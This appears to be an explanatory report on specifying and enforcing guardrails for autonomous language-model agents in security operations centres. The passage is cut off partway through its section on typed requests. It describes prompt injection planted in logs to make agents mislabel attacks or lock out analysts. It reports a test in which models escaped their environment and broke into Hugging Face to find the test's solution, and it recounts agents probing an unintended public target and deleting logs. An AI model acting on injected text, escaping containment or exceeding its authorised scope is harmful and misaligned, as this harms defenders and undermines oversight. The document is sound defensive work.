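# Guardrails for autonomous agents in security operations: how to specify, update and test them

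## Security operations, autonomous agents and guardrails

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Most of the work is reading alerts. A few alerts lead to containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer from the network or disabling a user's account. Security teams have begun to give some of this work to agents. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and calls tools to carry them out, so it can investigate an alert and, if its owners permit, contain the attack.

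A guardrail is a limit on what such an agent may do, together with the mechanism that enforces it. If a team writes "never isolate a domain controller" (the server that checks everyone's logins) into the agent's instructions, the model will usually comply, but nothing stops it when it doesn't. The instruction becomes a guardrail once a program between the agent and its tools blocks the command. This program, called the policy engine, runs outside the model, checks each proposed action against the rules, and returns allow, block or escalate. To escalate is to hold the action until a person decides on it. The rule set is the complete collection of rules in force at a given time. It is versioned so that people investigating an incident can see which rules applied at the time.

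### One alert, from log to containment

Suppose that at 02:10 a laptop in the finance department starts rewriting hundreds of files a minute and deletes the operating system's backup copies. This looks like ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

The alarm probably comes from the endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, a program on each computer that records what other programs do, checks it for signs of attack and carries out commands from the SOC. Endpoint alerts are the most common trigger for a response. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the security training organisation SANS, found that 86% of respondents' SOCs act on them, compared with 78% for automated alerts from the log system and 77% for reports from users.

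The log system, or SIEM (security information and event management), collects records from login servers, firewalls, mail systems and the EDR itself, and searches them for suspicious combinations. Here it shows what the EDR does not, that the laptop's owner logged in forty minutes earlier from a country where she has never worked, and that her account has since opened a connection to a file server.

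The automation platform, or SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), comes next. It runs playbooks, which are written or automated procedures for responding to one type of incident. The ransomware playbook opens a ticket, checks the suspicious program against databases of known malware, looks up the laptop's owner and importance in the asset inventory, and shows all this to an analyst.

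The analyst has to decide whether the attack is real. Backup software also rewrites files quickly, and an administrator moving data at two in the morning can look a lot like an intruder. If she believes the alert, she tells the EDR to isolate the laptop, cutting every connection except the EDR's link to the SOC, and tells the identity system to disable the account. She can reverse both commands in a minute or so, but if the machine turns out to be the server that runs payroll, an hour of work is still lost.

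An agent can take over any part of this path. The Australian government's May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, lists uses ranging from correlating alerts to executing several playbooks in parallel across simultaneous incidents, with people still overseeing high-impact decisions.

### Playbooks and agents

A playbook's author fixes the steps before any incident happens. The playbook might isolate the laptop if the malware database returns a match and otherwise send the ticket to an analyst. An agent chooses its steps during the incident. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before choosing the next one. Given the finance laptop, an agent might search the SIEM for the account, find the connection to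 the file server, inspect the programs running there, discover the same malware and propose isolating both machines.

A playbook needs fewer guardrails than an autonomous agent because a reviewer can read every action it can take and test each branch before switching it on. Data from the incident may determine which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one. If a log entry contains the words "this host is safe, close the ticket", an ordinary playbook handles them like any other text.

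Playbooks can cause harm. A script that isolates every machine with a ransomware alert will eventually isolate a domain controller, so sensible teams give it a list of machines to leave alone, which is a guardrail. But most of a playbook's limits are already in the script. An agent generates its steps as it runs, so somebody has to write its limits separately and enforce them on whatever it proposes.

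Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) describe the difference with a five-level scale in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*. They rate a system that uses tools with preset logic as moderate risk, one that plans and acts with little oversight as high risk, and one that plans, acts and learns continuously as very high risk and hard to audit. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the ordering seems right. In return for the extra risk, they explain, an organisation gets an agent that can widen its search to related users, machines and network traffic when the first evidence warrants it, whereas fixed rules struggle when attack patterns change.

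Buyers may have trouble telling whether a product is an agent or a playbook. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of building an agent for a working SOC, notes that there is little documentation beyond marketing material on how commercial AI assistants for SOCs work. A product sold as an agent could be a playbook with a language model writing the summary, in which case it would not need many of the controls used to limit agents. Buyers can find out by asking which component chooses the next action.

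### Three sources of harm

The most obvious source is the agent's own errors. The agent may mistake an administrator's data migration for ransomware and cut off a healthy file server, or mistake ransomware for a migration and close the ticket. Language models also hallucinate, producing confident statements with no basis in the evidence. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 63% of the 536 security and IT staff surveyed reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the previous twelve months, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times.

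Those figures cover all AI security tools, including ones that only advise, so they are not error rates for agents. A rise in reported failures also partly reflects heavier use. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and the SANS Institute lists fourteen sponsors, most of them technology vendors. Any bias from these ties would probably have made the failures look rarer.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in data an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and evidence as one stream of text and can confuse the two. SOCs are unusually exposed because so much of the data they read comes from attackers. A login server may record whatever username a visitor typed, a web server may record whatever browser name the visitor's software sent, and a phishing email under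 investigation is written entirely by the attacker.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of injection through logs, assumes an attacker with no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter logs once the SIEM has collected them. The attacker only needs to send traffic to the organisation's public servers, which record it in logs that the model later reads. The attacker wants the model to label a malicious event benign, leave the attack out of its summary or recommend doing nothing. The model in this study cannot call tools, but a false label can still delay containment. If the same model could disable accounts, the attacker could try to make it lock out the analysts.

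Such attacks succeed more easily against some products than others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 attack called HOUYI that compromised 31 of 36 real applications built on language models. Current products may well be more resistant. The survey also cites a benchmark of 97 tasks, including email management, in which defences that made agents harder to hijack also made them worse at completing their tasks.

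A policy engine can block an injected command to disable forty accounts, but it has nothing to evaluate when injected text persuades the agent to propose no action.

The remaining source of harm is correct reasoning from outdated records. Suppose the asset inventory lists a server as a test machine, and the rules let the agent isolate test machines without asking. Six weeks ago another team moved payroll onto that server, and nobody updated the inventory. The agent finds real malware on the server, checks the inventory and isolates the server as the rules allow, which stops payroll. A better model would do the same, and so would a policy engine that uses the same inventory. A policy engine is the usual remedy for the other two problems, but it helps with this one only if someone also checks the age of the record.

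There is little evidence on how often this happens, and the nearest figures concern missing records rather than stale ones. Crowley reports that only 45% of SOCs monitor industrial equipment, building systems and similar devices at least partly, and only 16% monitor all the at-risk ones. In a separate module for 69 senior security executives, 24% named a lack of enterprise-wide visibility as the biggest barrier to getting full value from the SOC, the most common answer. An organisation that doesn't know what it owns is unlikely to have current notes on how critical each machine is, but this is an inference.

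### A blocked action can do harm too

In the example of the laptop at 02:14, if a guardrail blocks the isolation, the malware goes on encrypting files and the stolen account stays connected to the file server. The same happens if the policy engine escalates while the person on call is asleep, and automated attacks leave little time for somebody to wake up. A team that counts only wrongful isolations will have excellent figures even as it keeps tightening its rules until the agent can do almost nothing.

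The same strictness can't suit every machine, because some outages cost far more than others. As a rough rule, isolating a machine is worthwhile when the probability that the attack is real, multiplied by the damage that isolation would prevent, exceeds the cost of the outage. In an invented example, ransomware spreading from a laptop would cost £200,000, and losing the laptop for a morning would cost £500. Isolating the laptop then makes sense at any probability above 0.25%, so waiting for near-certainty would risk a large loss to avoid a small one. If the same attack were spreading from the payroll server, where an outage would cost £100,000, the threshold would be 50%.

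Without an agent, an alert may not be investigated at all. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites 2025 SANS data in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace; in many organisations, nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) gives newer figures from a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOC work and so benefits from high numbers. The survey found that teams never investigate or validate 55% of alerts, and that 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. The two estimates of uninvestigated alerts are close enough to be believable. Neither measures how many real attacks get through, because many alerts are false alarms.

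### How far defensive agents act alone

The goal of autonomous cyber defence is older than language models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute studied defensive agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulated networks) and concluded in a joint report that autonomous cyber defence was still years away. In late 2026 the tools exist, and most organisations use them with a person in the loop, as official advice favours for high-impact actions.

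AI is now common in SOCs. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use it, though only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. Fully autonomous use is much rarer. In Bromiley's survey, 78% of respondents actively use AI for security, and 7% of those users, or between 5% and 6% of all respondents, called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning that the AI operates with very little oversight. A larger share, 39%, use AI for automated incident response, but that figure doesn't separate actions that wait for approval from those that don't. Containment depends on confirming that a threat is real, and only 30% were confident in AI doing this without human review.

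Smaller studies of practitioners had similar findings. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on 25 SOC practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts who used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system data, not to make decisions. GPT-4 is now an old model, so that result may reflect habits at the time more than current ones.

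Vendors' surveys measure autonomy more directly. Darktrace, which sells software that responds to attacks autonomously, reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 14% of respondents said AI in their SOC can act independently, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70% said it acts with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. Independent action was reported by 18% of chief information security officers (CISOs) and 9% of threat analysts. The analysts are closer to the work, which is some reason to prefer the lower number. *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations* (Turner, 2026) reports a survey of 650 CISOs for Splunk, another vendor. The 6% is out of date, since SecurityBrief UK dates the fieldwork to July and August 2025.

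Kelly reports a much higher figure from the Dropzone survey, with 39% using AI for autonomous investigations, but an investigation gathers evidence and need not contain an attack. Wording probably also explains the gap between Bromiley's 7% and Darktrace's 14%. A SOC that only lets an agent isolate laptops unaided belongs in the 14% but might not call its deployment fully autonomous. A fair guess is that between one in twenty and one in seven SOCs let AI contain an attack without human approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies also hesitate to let AI act in IT operations without human approval.

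One published figure seems to contradict this. Shahriar and colleagues report that 85.7% of defensive systems can execute some actions autonomously, compared with 100% of offensive systems, which are built to probe or attack other systems. They counted systems described in research papers, not systems in use, and assigned each to one of four levels.

| Level | What the system does | Defensive systems | Offensive systems |
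|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommends only | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator as a copilot | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | Executes parts of a workflow, with approval at critical points | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Plans and executes end to end with minimal or no human intervention | 5 | 39 |
| Total | | 35 | 47 |

The 85.7% figure counts all defensive systems at level 1 or above (30 of 35), and half of those 30 are copilots. If copilots are not counted, the defensive share falls to 15 of 35, or 42.9%, while the offensive share barely changes, to 44 of 47. Shahriar and colleagues also report that 85.7% of defensive systems keep an approval gate, but that figure counts levels 0 to 2. The two percentages match only because levels 0 and 3 each contain five systems.

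Level 3, the row for agents that act alone, contains 14.3% of the defensive systems and 83.0% of the offensive ones. The share of defensive systems that would isolate a computer unasked is lower than 14.3%, because one of the five at this level handles threat intelligence, the gathering and analysis of information about attackers. Only six papers in the collection deal with incident response. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the rarity of fully autonomous response to the consequences of actions such as quarantining machines or cutting network connections.

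## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

A team has to decide what an agent may do alone for each action, and often for each kind of target, rather than for the agent as a whole. The same agent may hold credentials to isolate both laptops and domain controllers. Isolating a laptop by mistake disrupts one person's morning, while isolating a domain controller by mistake stops the whole company from logging in.

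### Listing and grading the actions

The list of actions to review should start from what the agent's credentials allow, which is often more than its owners intended. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, gives the example of an agent that a company sets up to install patches, with write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. Listing the agent's permissions would at least have shown that it could delete logs, which a list of its intended jobs would have missed.

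Each action then needs three grades. Reversibility is how quickly and completely someone can undo the action. Damage if wrong is the harm the action does when there is no attack. Damage from delay is the harm a real attack does while the agent waits for a person's approval. The grades below are illustrative, and another organisation could reasonably disagree with several.

| Action | Reversibility | Damage if wrong | Cost of delay |
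|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs for an account | Nothing to undo | Low, though it may expose private data | Low |
| Quarantine an email | Full, in minutes | A late message | Moderate, as more people may open it |
| Delete an email permanently | None | A lost message | No higher than for quarantine |
| Isolate an office laptop | Full, in minutes | One person's lost work | High if ransomware is spreading |
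| Disable a user's account | Full, in minutes | One person locked out | High while an intruder is using it |
| Isolate a domain controller | Slow if administrators need it to log in | Failed logins across the company | High |
| Revoke every credential in the company | Days of resets | Everyone locked out | High in a real mass theft, which is rare |

Teams can often improve an action's grade by changing the action. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) considers an agent that removes phishing messages from mailboxes, where one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. In his summary for the SANS Institute, he recommends moving the messages to a recoverable quarantine instead, so that an administrator can restore anything removed by mistake and the agent can handle routine removals alone.

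Published lists of criteria differ on whether they include urgency. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A team that uses only those criteria will tend to send urgent actions to a person, because none of them accounts for the harm of waiting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes time-criticality, along with consequence, reversibility, verifiability and adversarial exposure.

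Both additions are useful. Verifiability favours patching over containment, because a program can test a patch before anyone installs it, but no equivalent test can show in advance that isolating a server is right. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Adversarial exposure is how easily an attacker can provoke the action. If thirty failed logins make the agent disable an account, an attacker can lock out anyone whose username they know.

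### The break-even probability

The grades become more useful with rough prices attached, because a team can then turn the earlier rule of thumb into a threshold for each action. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the loss that acting now avoids, after subtracting the cost of the outage, and C the cost of acting when there is no attack. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it beats doing nothing when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

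**p > C / (B + C)**

In an invented example, isolating an infected laptop avoids a loss of $50,000 (B), and isolating a healthy one costs $500 (C). The threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. If B is $500,000 and C is $2 million for a domain controller, the threshold is 80%, even though isolating it in a real attack avoids ten times the loss. A team that can't estimate B and C for every machine can set them for each criticality tier instead. These tiers rank systems by how much damage their loss would do, and Tier 0 is the most critical.

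The value of p is often lower than people expect. Imagine a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless events, on a network where 0.5% of the events it examines are attacks. Out of 20,000 events, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 398 of the 19,900 harmless events. Only 95 of the 493 alerts are real, so p is 19%.

At a 19% probability of infection, the agent should isolate the laptop but leave the domain controller alone. It will isolate about four healthy laptops for every infected one, which is worthwhile on these figures but will annoy people. A team that hasn't warned staff may end up switching the agent off within a week.

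A second piece of evidence can raise p substantially. If another detector with the same accuracy examines those 493 alerts, it will flag about 90 of the 95 real attacks and 8 of the 398 false alarms. That raises p to 92%, which is high enough to justify isolating even the domain controller. But this calculation is valid only if the two detectors make independent mistakes. A large data migration can trigger one alarm for mass file changes and another for unusual network traffic, in which case the second alarm adds very little evidence of an attack.

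The same caution applies when one language model checks another's verdict. The chance that an error gets past both equals the product of their error rates only if the errors are independent. Ghanem shows that the covariance of the errors has to be added to that product, and argues that models with similar training data will tend to miss the same things. He treats this as a hypothesis for systems that build, defend and test software together, though measurements on pairs of models suggest the same. An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for p unless someone has compared it with how past alerts turned out.

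The prices are also guesses, but this matters less for some actions than others. If B for the laptop is a tenth of the estimate, the threshold rises to only 9%, and the agent should still act at 19%. A payroll server is a much worse candidate for autonomy if estimates of its threshold range from 15% to 60%. The formula also treats each action separately. Isolating one laptop may cost $500, but isolating every laptop in the finance department on the last day of the quarter will cost far more per laptop, so a low threshold needs a cap on how many machines the agent can isolate.

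### Acting now or asking someone

The break-even formula compares acting with doing nothing, but an agent can usually ask a person. Let D be the extra damage a real attack does while the agent waits for an answer. If the person always answers correctly, acting alone is better than asking when p exceeds C / (C + D). This is the earlier formula with D in place of the whole loss avoided.

This changes the answer for the laptop. During the day an analyst might respond in a minute, while the malware does another $500 of damage. The threshold for acting alone is then 50%, so at 19% the agent should ask. At night the on-call analyst might take half an hour to wake up and log in, and the malware might do $20,000 of damage. The threshold falls to 2.4%, so the agent should act. If a team gives the agent one setting for all hours, it will handle the same alert wrongly for part of the day.

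For the domain controller, waiting for the on-call analyst costs at most B, even if the attack does all its damage first. The threshold for acting alone therefore never drops below 80%, however slow the analyst is. The agent may still be able to take a smaller action, such as disabling the one account the intruder is using. If that would avoid a $200,000 loss and cost $2,000 when wrong, its threshold compared with doing nothing is 1%. Looking for a smaller action first would make many arguments over whether an agent should isolate a critical server easier to settle.

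### Zeltser's matrix

Most organisations have not written down which actions an agent may take alone. Zeltser cites the 2026 SANS AI survey, in which 41% of organisations said they use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% said they use it informally with no policy. He notes that without a written record, anyone who wants to know what the AI is allowed to do must search configurations and procedures and ask the people who wrote them.

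Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, published in August 2026, is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions: how independently the AI may act, who answers for its actions, where a person can approve or reverse them, what harm remains possible, and what would prompt a review of the decision. Zeltser distinguishes an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). An agent can have the authority to delete email but not the autonomy to do so without approval.

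The matrix has five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- **Independent:** the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

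According to the summary for the SANS Institute, moving up from Supervised to Conditional is the biggest jump, since a person no longer approves each action beforehand. A vendor could use "human oversight" to describe either level, so buyers should ask which one the vendor means.

The levels apply to each kind of action within a workflow. Zeltser sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, which works well for a phishing agent that may read every mailbox but needs approval to delete. The classes are too coarse for containment, since isolating a laptop and isolating a domain controller would presumably both count as writing. A security team should name the target as well, as in this invented row:

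| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Contain suspected ransomware on office laptops |
| Autonomy | Search logs: Independent. Isolate a laptop: Conditional, up to five an hour. Disable an account: Supervised |
| Accountable person | Head of the SOC |
| Gate | The analyst on duty reviews each isolation and can release the laptop |
| Residual risk | The agent isolates healthy laptops; the hourly cap limits the disruption |
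| Reevaluation trigger | Two isolations of executives' laptops in error, a new model version, or 31 March 2027 |

A first version of the matrix is quick to write because it needs only two or three rows covering the authority an agent already holds. The matrix also names a person, so people are less likely to assume that somebody else approved the agent's permissions. But it is only a document, and Zeltser says each row still needs to be enforced through permission settings or, where the tools fall short, a manual check. It is also little help with conditions that change by the hour.

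### SecODD's operating domain

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, deal with those conditions more directly. Their framework borrows the operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars. This is the set of conditions in which an automated system may drive, such as motorways in dry weather. The security version covers assets, times, data sensitivity and responses. In their notation,

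**ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P**

where A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible responses. The product on the right contains every combination of the four, and the organisation authorises some of them. Permission to isolate a machine therefore depends on which machine it is, what it holds and what else is happening that night. The paper's example for a company SOC looks like this:

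| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production computers, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze periods |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials company-wide, change policy across tenants |

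A list for each dimension is easy to read but less precise than the formula. A team might want to let an agent isolate laptops during a server migration, because the migration doesn't touch them. The formula permits that combination, but the example rules out migration periods for every machine.

The framework also has four control states. In the advisory state, the agent proposes and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone, provided someone can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that a person authorised beforehand, and a person must review them afterwards. In the halt state, the agent stops and keeps only minimal authority. Kang and colleagues also estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the agent in time.

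In the first scenario, an agent in the reversible state detects mass file renaming on a critical application server and concludes that it is ransomware. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes a service principal, which is an account that software uses to log in to other systems. The renaming is part of an approved bulk migration, and isolating the server interrupts a service that customers use.

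The action then fails the audit's operating-domain check because the organisation never recorded the migration window. The other checks pass: the logs are complete, a person could have intervened within the time limit, and the rollback works. Kang and colleagues hold the organisation that deployed the agent mostly responsible, for failing to connect it to the change calendar, and assign smaller shares to the supplier and the infrastructure provider. They propose dropping the agent to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset.

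The rule about missing information is the most valuable of these. A policy engine that treats a missing migration record as permission will allow the isolation. If the engine instead requires a current change calendar before the agent can act, a person will make the decision when the connection fails. However, a broken calendar feed will also stop the agent from isolating machines during real attacks, so someone has to watch the feed.

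Two details of the scenario deserve more caution than the paper gives them. The framework lists freezing a service principal on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action, but the scenario puts it in the reversible state along with the isolation. A team could easily make the same mistake by grading a whole playbook by its mildest step. Under the framework, a severe ransomware alert combined with a fresh integrity check can also temporarily extend the domain to production machines, and the migration could trigger such an alert. An exception for severe alerts is reasonable when delay would do serious harm, but in this case it widens the agent's authority based on the evidence most likely to be mistaken.

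In the other scenario, an organisation uses login codes that change about every thirty seconds and depend on synchronised clocks. Maintenance makes the clocks drift, many codes fail, and an agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords. It revokes credentials across the organisation, and people learn of it only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove company-wide revocation from the agent's default authority and require two people to approve any high-impact action on accounts. The agent could still take smaller steps, such as slowing login attempts or blocking their source.

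The evaluation's passes and failures come from applying the framework to invented scenarios, and nobody has measured whether a SOC that uses it has fewer wrongful isolations. The scenarios are still useful as a checklist, since any team can ask what its own agent would do during a migration or a clock fault.

### Moving the human decision earlier

An action envelope is the set of actions, targets and conditions that a person authorises in advance, so that the agent needs no approval at the time. A row at Zeltser's Conditional level and an operating domain in SecODD are both ways to write one. People still decide whether the agent may isolate finance laptops at two in the morning, but they decide beforehand, during working hours, when they can consult the finance department.

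The idea predates language-model agents. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, recommended that policymakers set thresholds for authorising autonomous defence agents. Agents that could make riskier decisions would have to be more capable and trustworthy, and the thresholds might also vary with the threat. An agent could then be authorised to act on laptops long before it was allowed to act on servers.

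*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) applies the same approach to critical infrastructure. Its envelope lists permitted actions and the assets the agent must never alter, sets time limits on each action, and specifies a safe state for when sensors fail or confidence drops. The agent must hand over to a person, or fall back to reduced authority, if an action runs too long, confidence is too low, the risk is too high or the effects reach other organisations.

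Yazdinejad and colleagues illustrate this with an electricity substation, where an agent detects malicious commands aimed at the protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. The agent may isolate parts of the network, reroute control traffic, block suspicious sources and set up decoys on its own, but it needs a person's authorisation to change the relays' protection logic or operate physical switches. They argue that isolation may have to happen within milliseconds, before any person could understand the alarm. A conventional automated rule would probably have to carry out that final step, because a language-model agent that reasons through several steps takes much longer. The example is stylised, and they describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

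Time limits are also useful outside power grids. If an isolation ends after an hour unless someone renews it, a mistake at night does less damage, which lowers C. But a correct isolation would also expire, reconnecting an infected laptop to the network. A team could apply the limit to machines where an outage would do more harm than an hour of further infection, and leave it off for laptops.

A team that decides early also decides without the facts of the incident. This matters little for the laptop, because few facts an analyst might discover at 02:14 would change the decision. For a payroll server, the decision might well depend on whether the pay run has finished, whether a backup server is ready, or whether the vendor is working on the machine. An envelope suits actions for which such details rarely matter. Where they do matter, the team should either write them into the envelope as conditions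 or keep a person involved in the decision.

### How much autonomy to allow

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. They say system designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, never the agent. Until standards and testing mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also recommend increasing autonomy in stages.

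A month later, the heads of the same agencies put more weight on speed. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) urges leaders to prepare for fast containment. It says that attackers already use AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same," but it does not say that agents should contain attacks without approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed agents in cyber defence more directly on 24 July, after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure its models' maximum hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's solution. The directorate concluded that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, but that nobody should assume they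 will behave as intended. It advises defenders to begin with lower-risk uses, widen autonomy as assurance improves, and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

Two US government agencies co-wrote the May guidance, but the country's national cyber strategy of March 2026 pledges to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

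People who want more autonomy argue that slow defence is now the larger risk. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion article, accepts human review for most decisions but argues that waiting for it can mean losing to a fast enough attacker. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known exploitation fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, by the chief executive of the security company Owl Cyber Defense, argues for removing people from tactical decisions altogether.

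The exploitation figures are alarming, but they support faster patching more than unsupervised containment, because they measure how soon attackers can start using a vulnerability, not how fast an intruder moves once inside. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington policy institute that strongly favours AI-enabled defence, also concentrates on patching. It acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled or pilot settings.

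Approval is also only part of the delay between alert and action. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* divides that delay into triage, gathering context, judging severity, escalation and approval, and cites a survey in which SOC teams used an average of 10.9 separate consoles. An agent that investigates and proposes one action can remove much of the delay while a person still approves the action. A SOC should measure approval time separately before using the whole delay as a reason to abolish approval.

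Both camps accept some limits on autonomy and some need for fast action. The CyberScoop article calls for fixed boundaries around the AI, and the Cipher Brief article proposes treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. On the cautious side, the Information Security Forum's *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* recommends human involvement by default but acknowledges that automated containment can help in the first seconds of an attack.

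Much then depends on whether "low-risk" describes a single action or the agent as a whole. If it describes the action, isolating an office laptop qualifies. The May guidance doesn't rule this out, since its examples of actions that need a checkpoint are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. If it describes the agent, hardly any agent that can contain threats qualifies, because its credentials reach sensitive systems. The first meaning seems better for deciding on autonomy, provided that the agent's credentials are narrow too. An agent with authority only over laptops can do limited damage even if someone hijacks it.

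The hard cases are production servers at night, when wrongly isolating a server and waiting a long time for approval both do serious damage. Neither the May guidance nor the Cipher Brief article compares the damage from wrongful containment with the damage from late containment, so a SOC has to estimate both from its own incidents. If the estimates are too uncertain to justify letting the agent act alone, the SOC can reduce the delay only by paying for an analyst to work overnight.

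## Writing the decisions as rules a machine can check

A policy engine can enforce a decision about what an agent may do only after someone writes it as a rule. People tend to leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention. Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, describes such a case in an article for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. He asked an agent to map the weak points of Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application, and set up a copy in his home lab for it to examine. The agent instead probed the public copy on the internet. It had followed his request, because he hadn't specified which copy to examine.

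Buchanan solved this by restricting the agent to the lab's range of IP addresses. A program can check whether an address is in that range, and the result doesn't depend on how the agent interpreted the task. Much of the work of writing rules is finding a test like this for each word in a policy.

### From a sentence to a rule

An experienced analyst knows roughly what "do not disrupt critical systems without approval" means, but a policy engine needs definitions of "disrupt", "critical" and "approval", and an instruction for cases where the data is missing.

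"Disrupt" has to become a list of actions. The team can make this list by marking the disruptive actions in its action catalogue, which is the closed list of actions the agent may propose, each with its parameters. It might mark isolating a computer, disabling an account, restarting a server and blocking a network address. The list will still have gaps, because an action can disrupt a system it doesn't name. For example, disabling the account that the payroll software uses to reach its database stops payroll, just as isolating the payroll server would. One fix is to give each such account the same criticality tier as the most critical system that depends on it.

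"Critical" becomes a field in a record, for example a tier of 0 or 1 in the asset inventory. The policy engine should look up this field itself. If the agent supplies the tier, a mistaken or hijacked agent can label the payroll server Tier 3 and isolate it.

"Approval" needs a careful definition, because an analyst who types "fine, go ahead" in a chat may be answering a different question. A safer definition is a record that the approval system creates and the agent can't edit. The record names an authorised approver, the action, the target and an expiry time, so approval to isolate one server doesn't cover another.

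Finally, a machine that joined the network yesterday may have no tier. As with a missing change calendar, the engine shouldn't treat the gap as permission, and escalating is usually better than blocking. The finished rule might look like this:

```
Applies to:   isolate_host, disable_account, restart_host, block_address
Look up:      the target's criticality tier in the asset inventory

Tier missing:                                  escalate
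Tier 0 or 1, no valid approval record:         escalate
Anything else:                                 no objection from this rule
```

Many written policies are far too vague for a machine to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security and safety of agents. In 61% of them, the agent received no explicit requirements. Another 24% set only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Benchmarks are not company policies, but their designers had to decide what counted as a failure, and most still did not write the rule down.

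### What the agent has to submit

A program can apply a precise rule reliably only if the agent's request is also precise. Suppose the agent writes, "The finance laptop looks badly infected, so I'll take it off the network and lock the user out until morning." The program would have to identify the laptop, separate the two proposed actions, and determine when morning begins. Searching for a forbidden word such as "isolate" wouldn't help, because the sentence doesn't use it. A second language model could interpret the sentence, but the check would depend on a model that can also misread text or follow injected instructions.

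The agent should therefore submit a typed request, in which each field accepts only one kind of value. The request to isolate the laptop might look like this, with a separate request for disabling the account:

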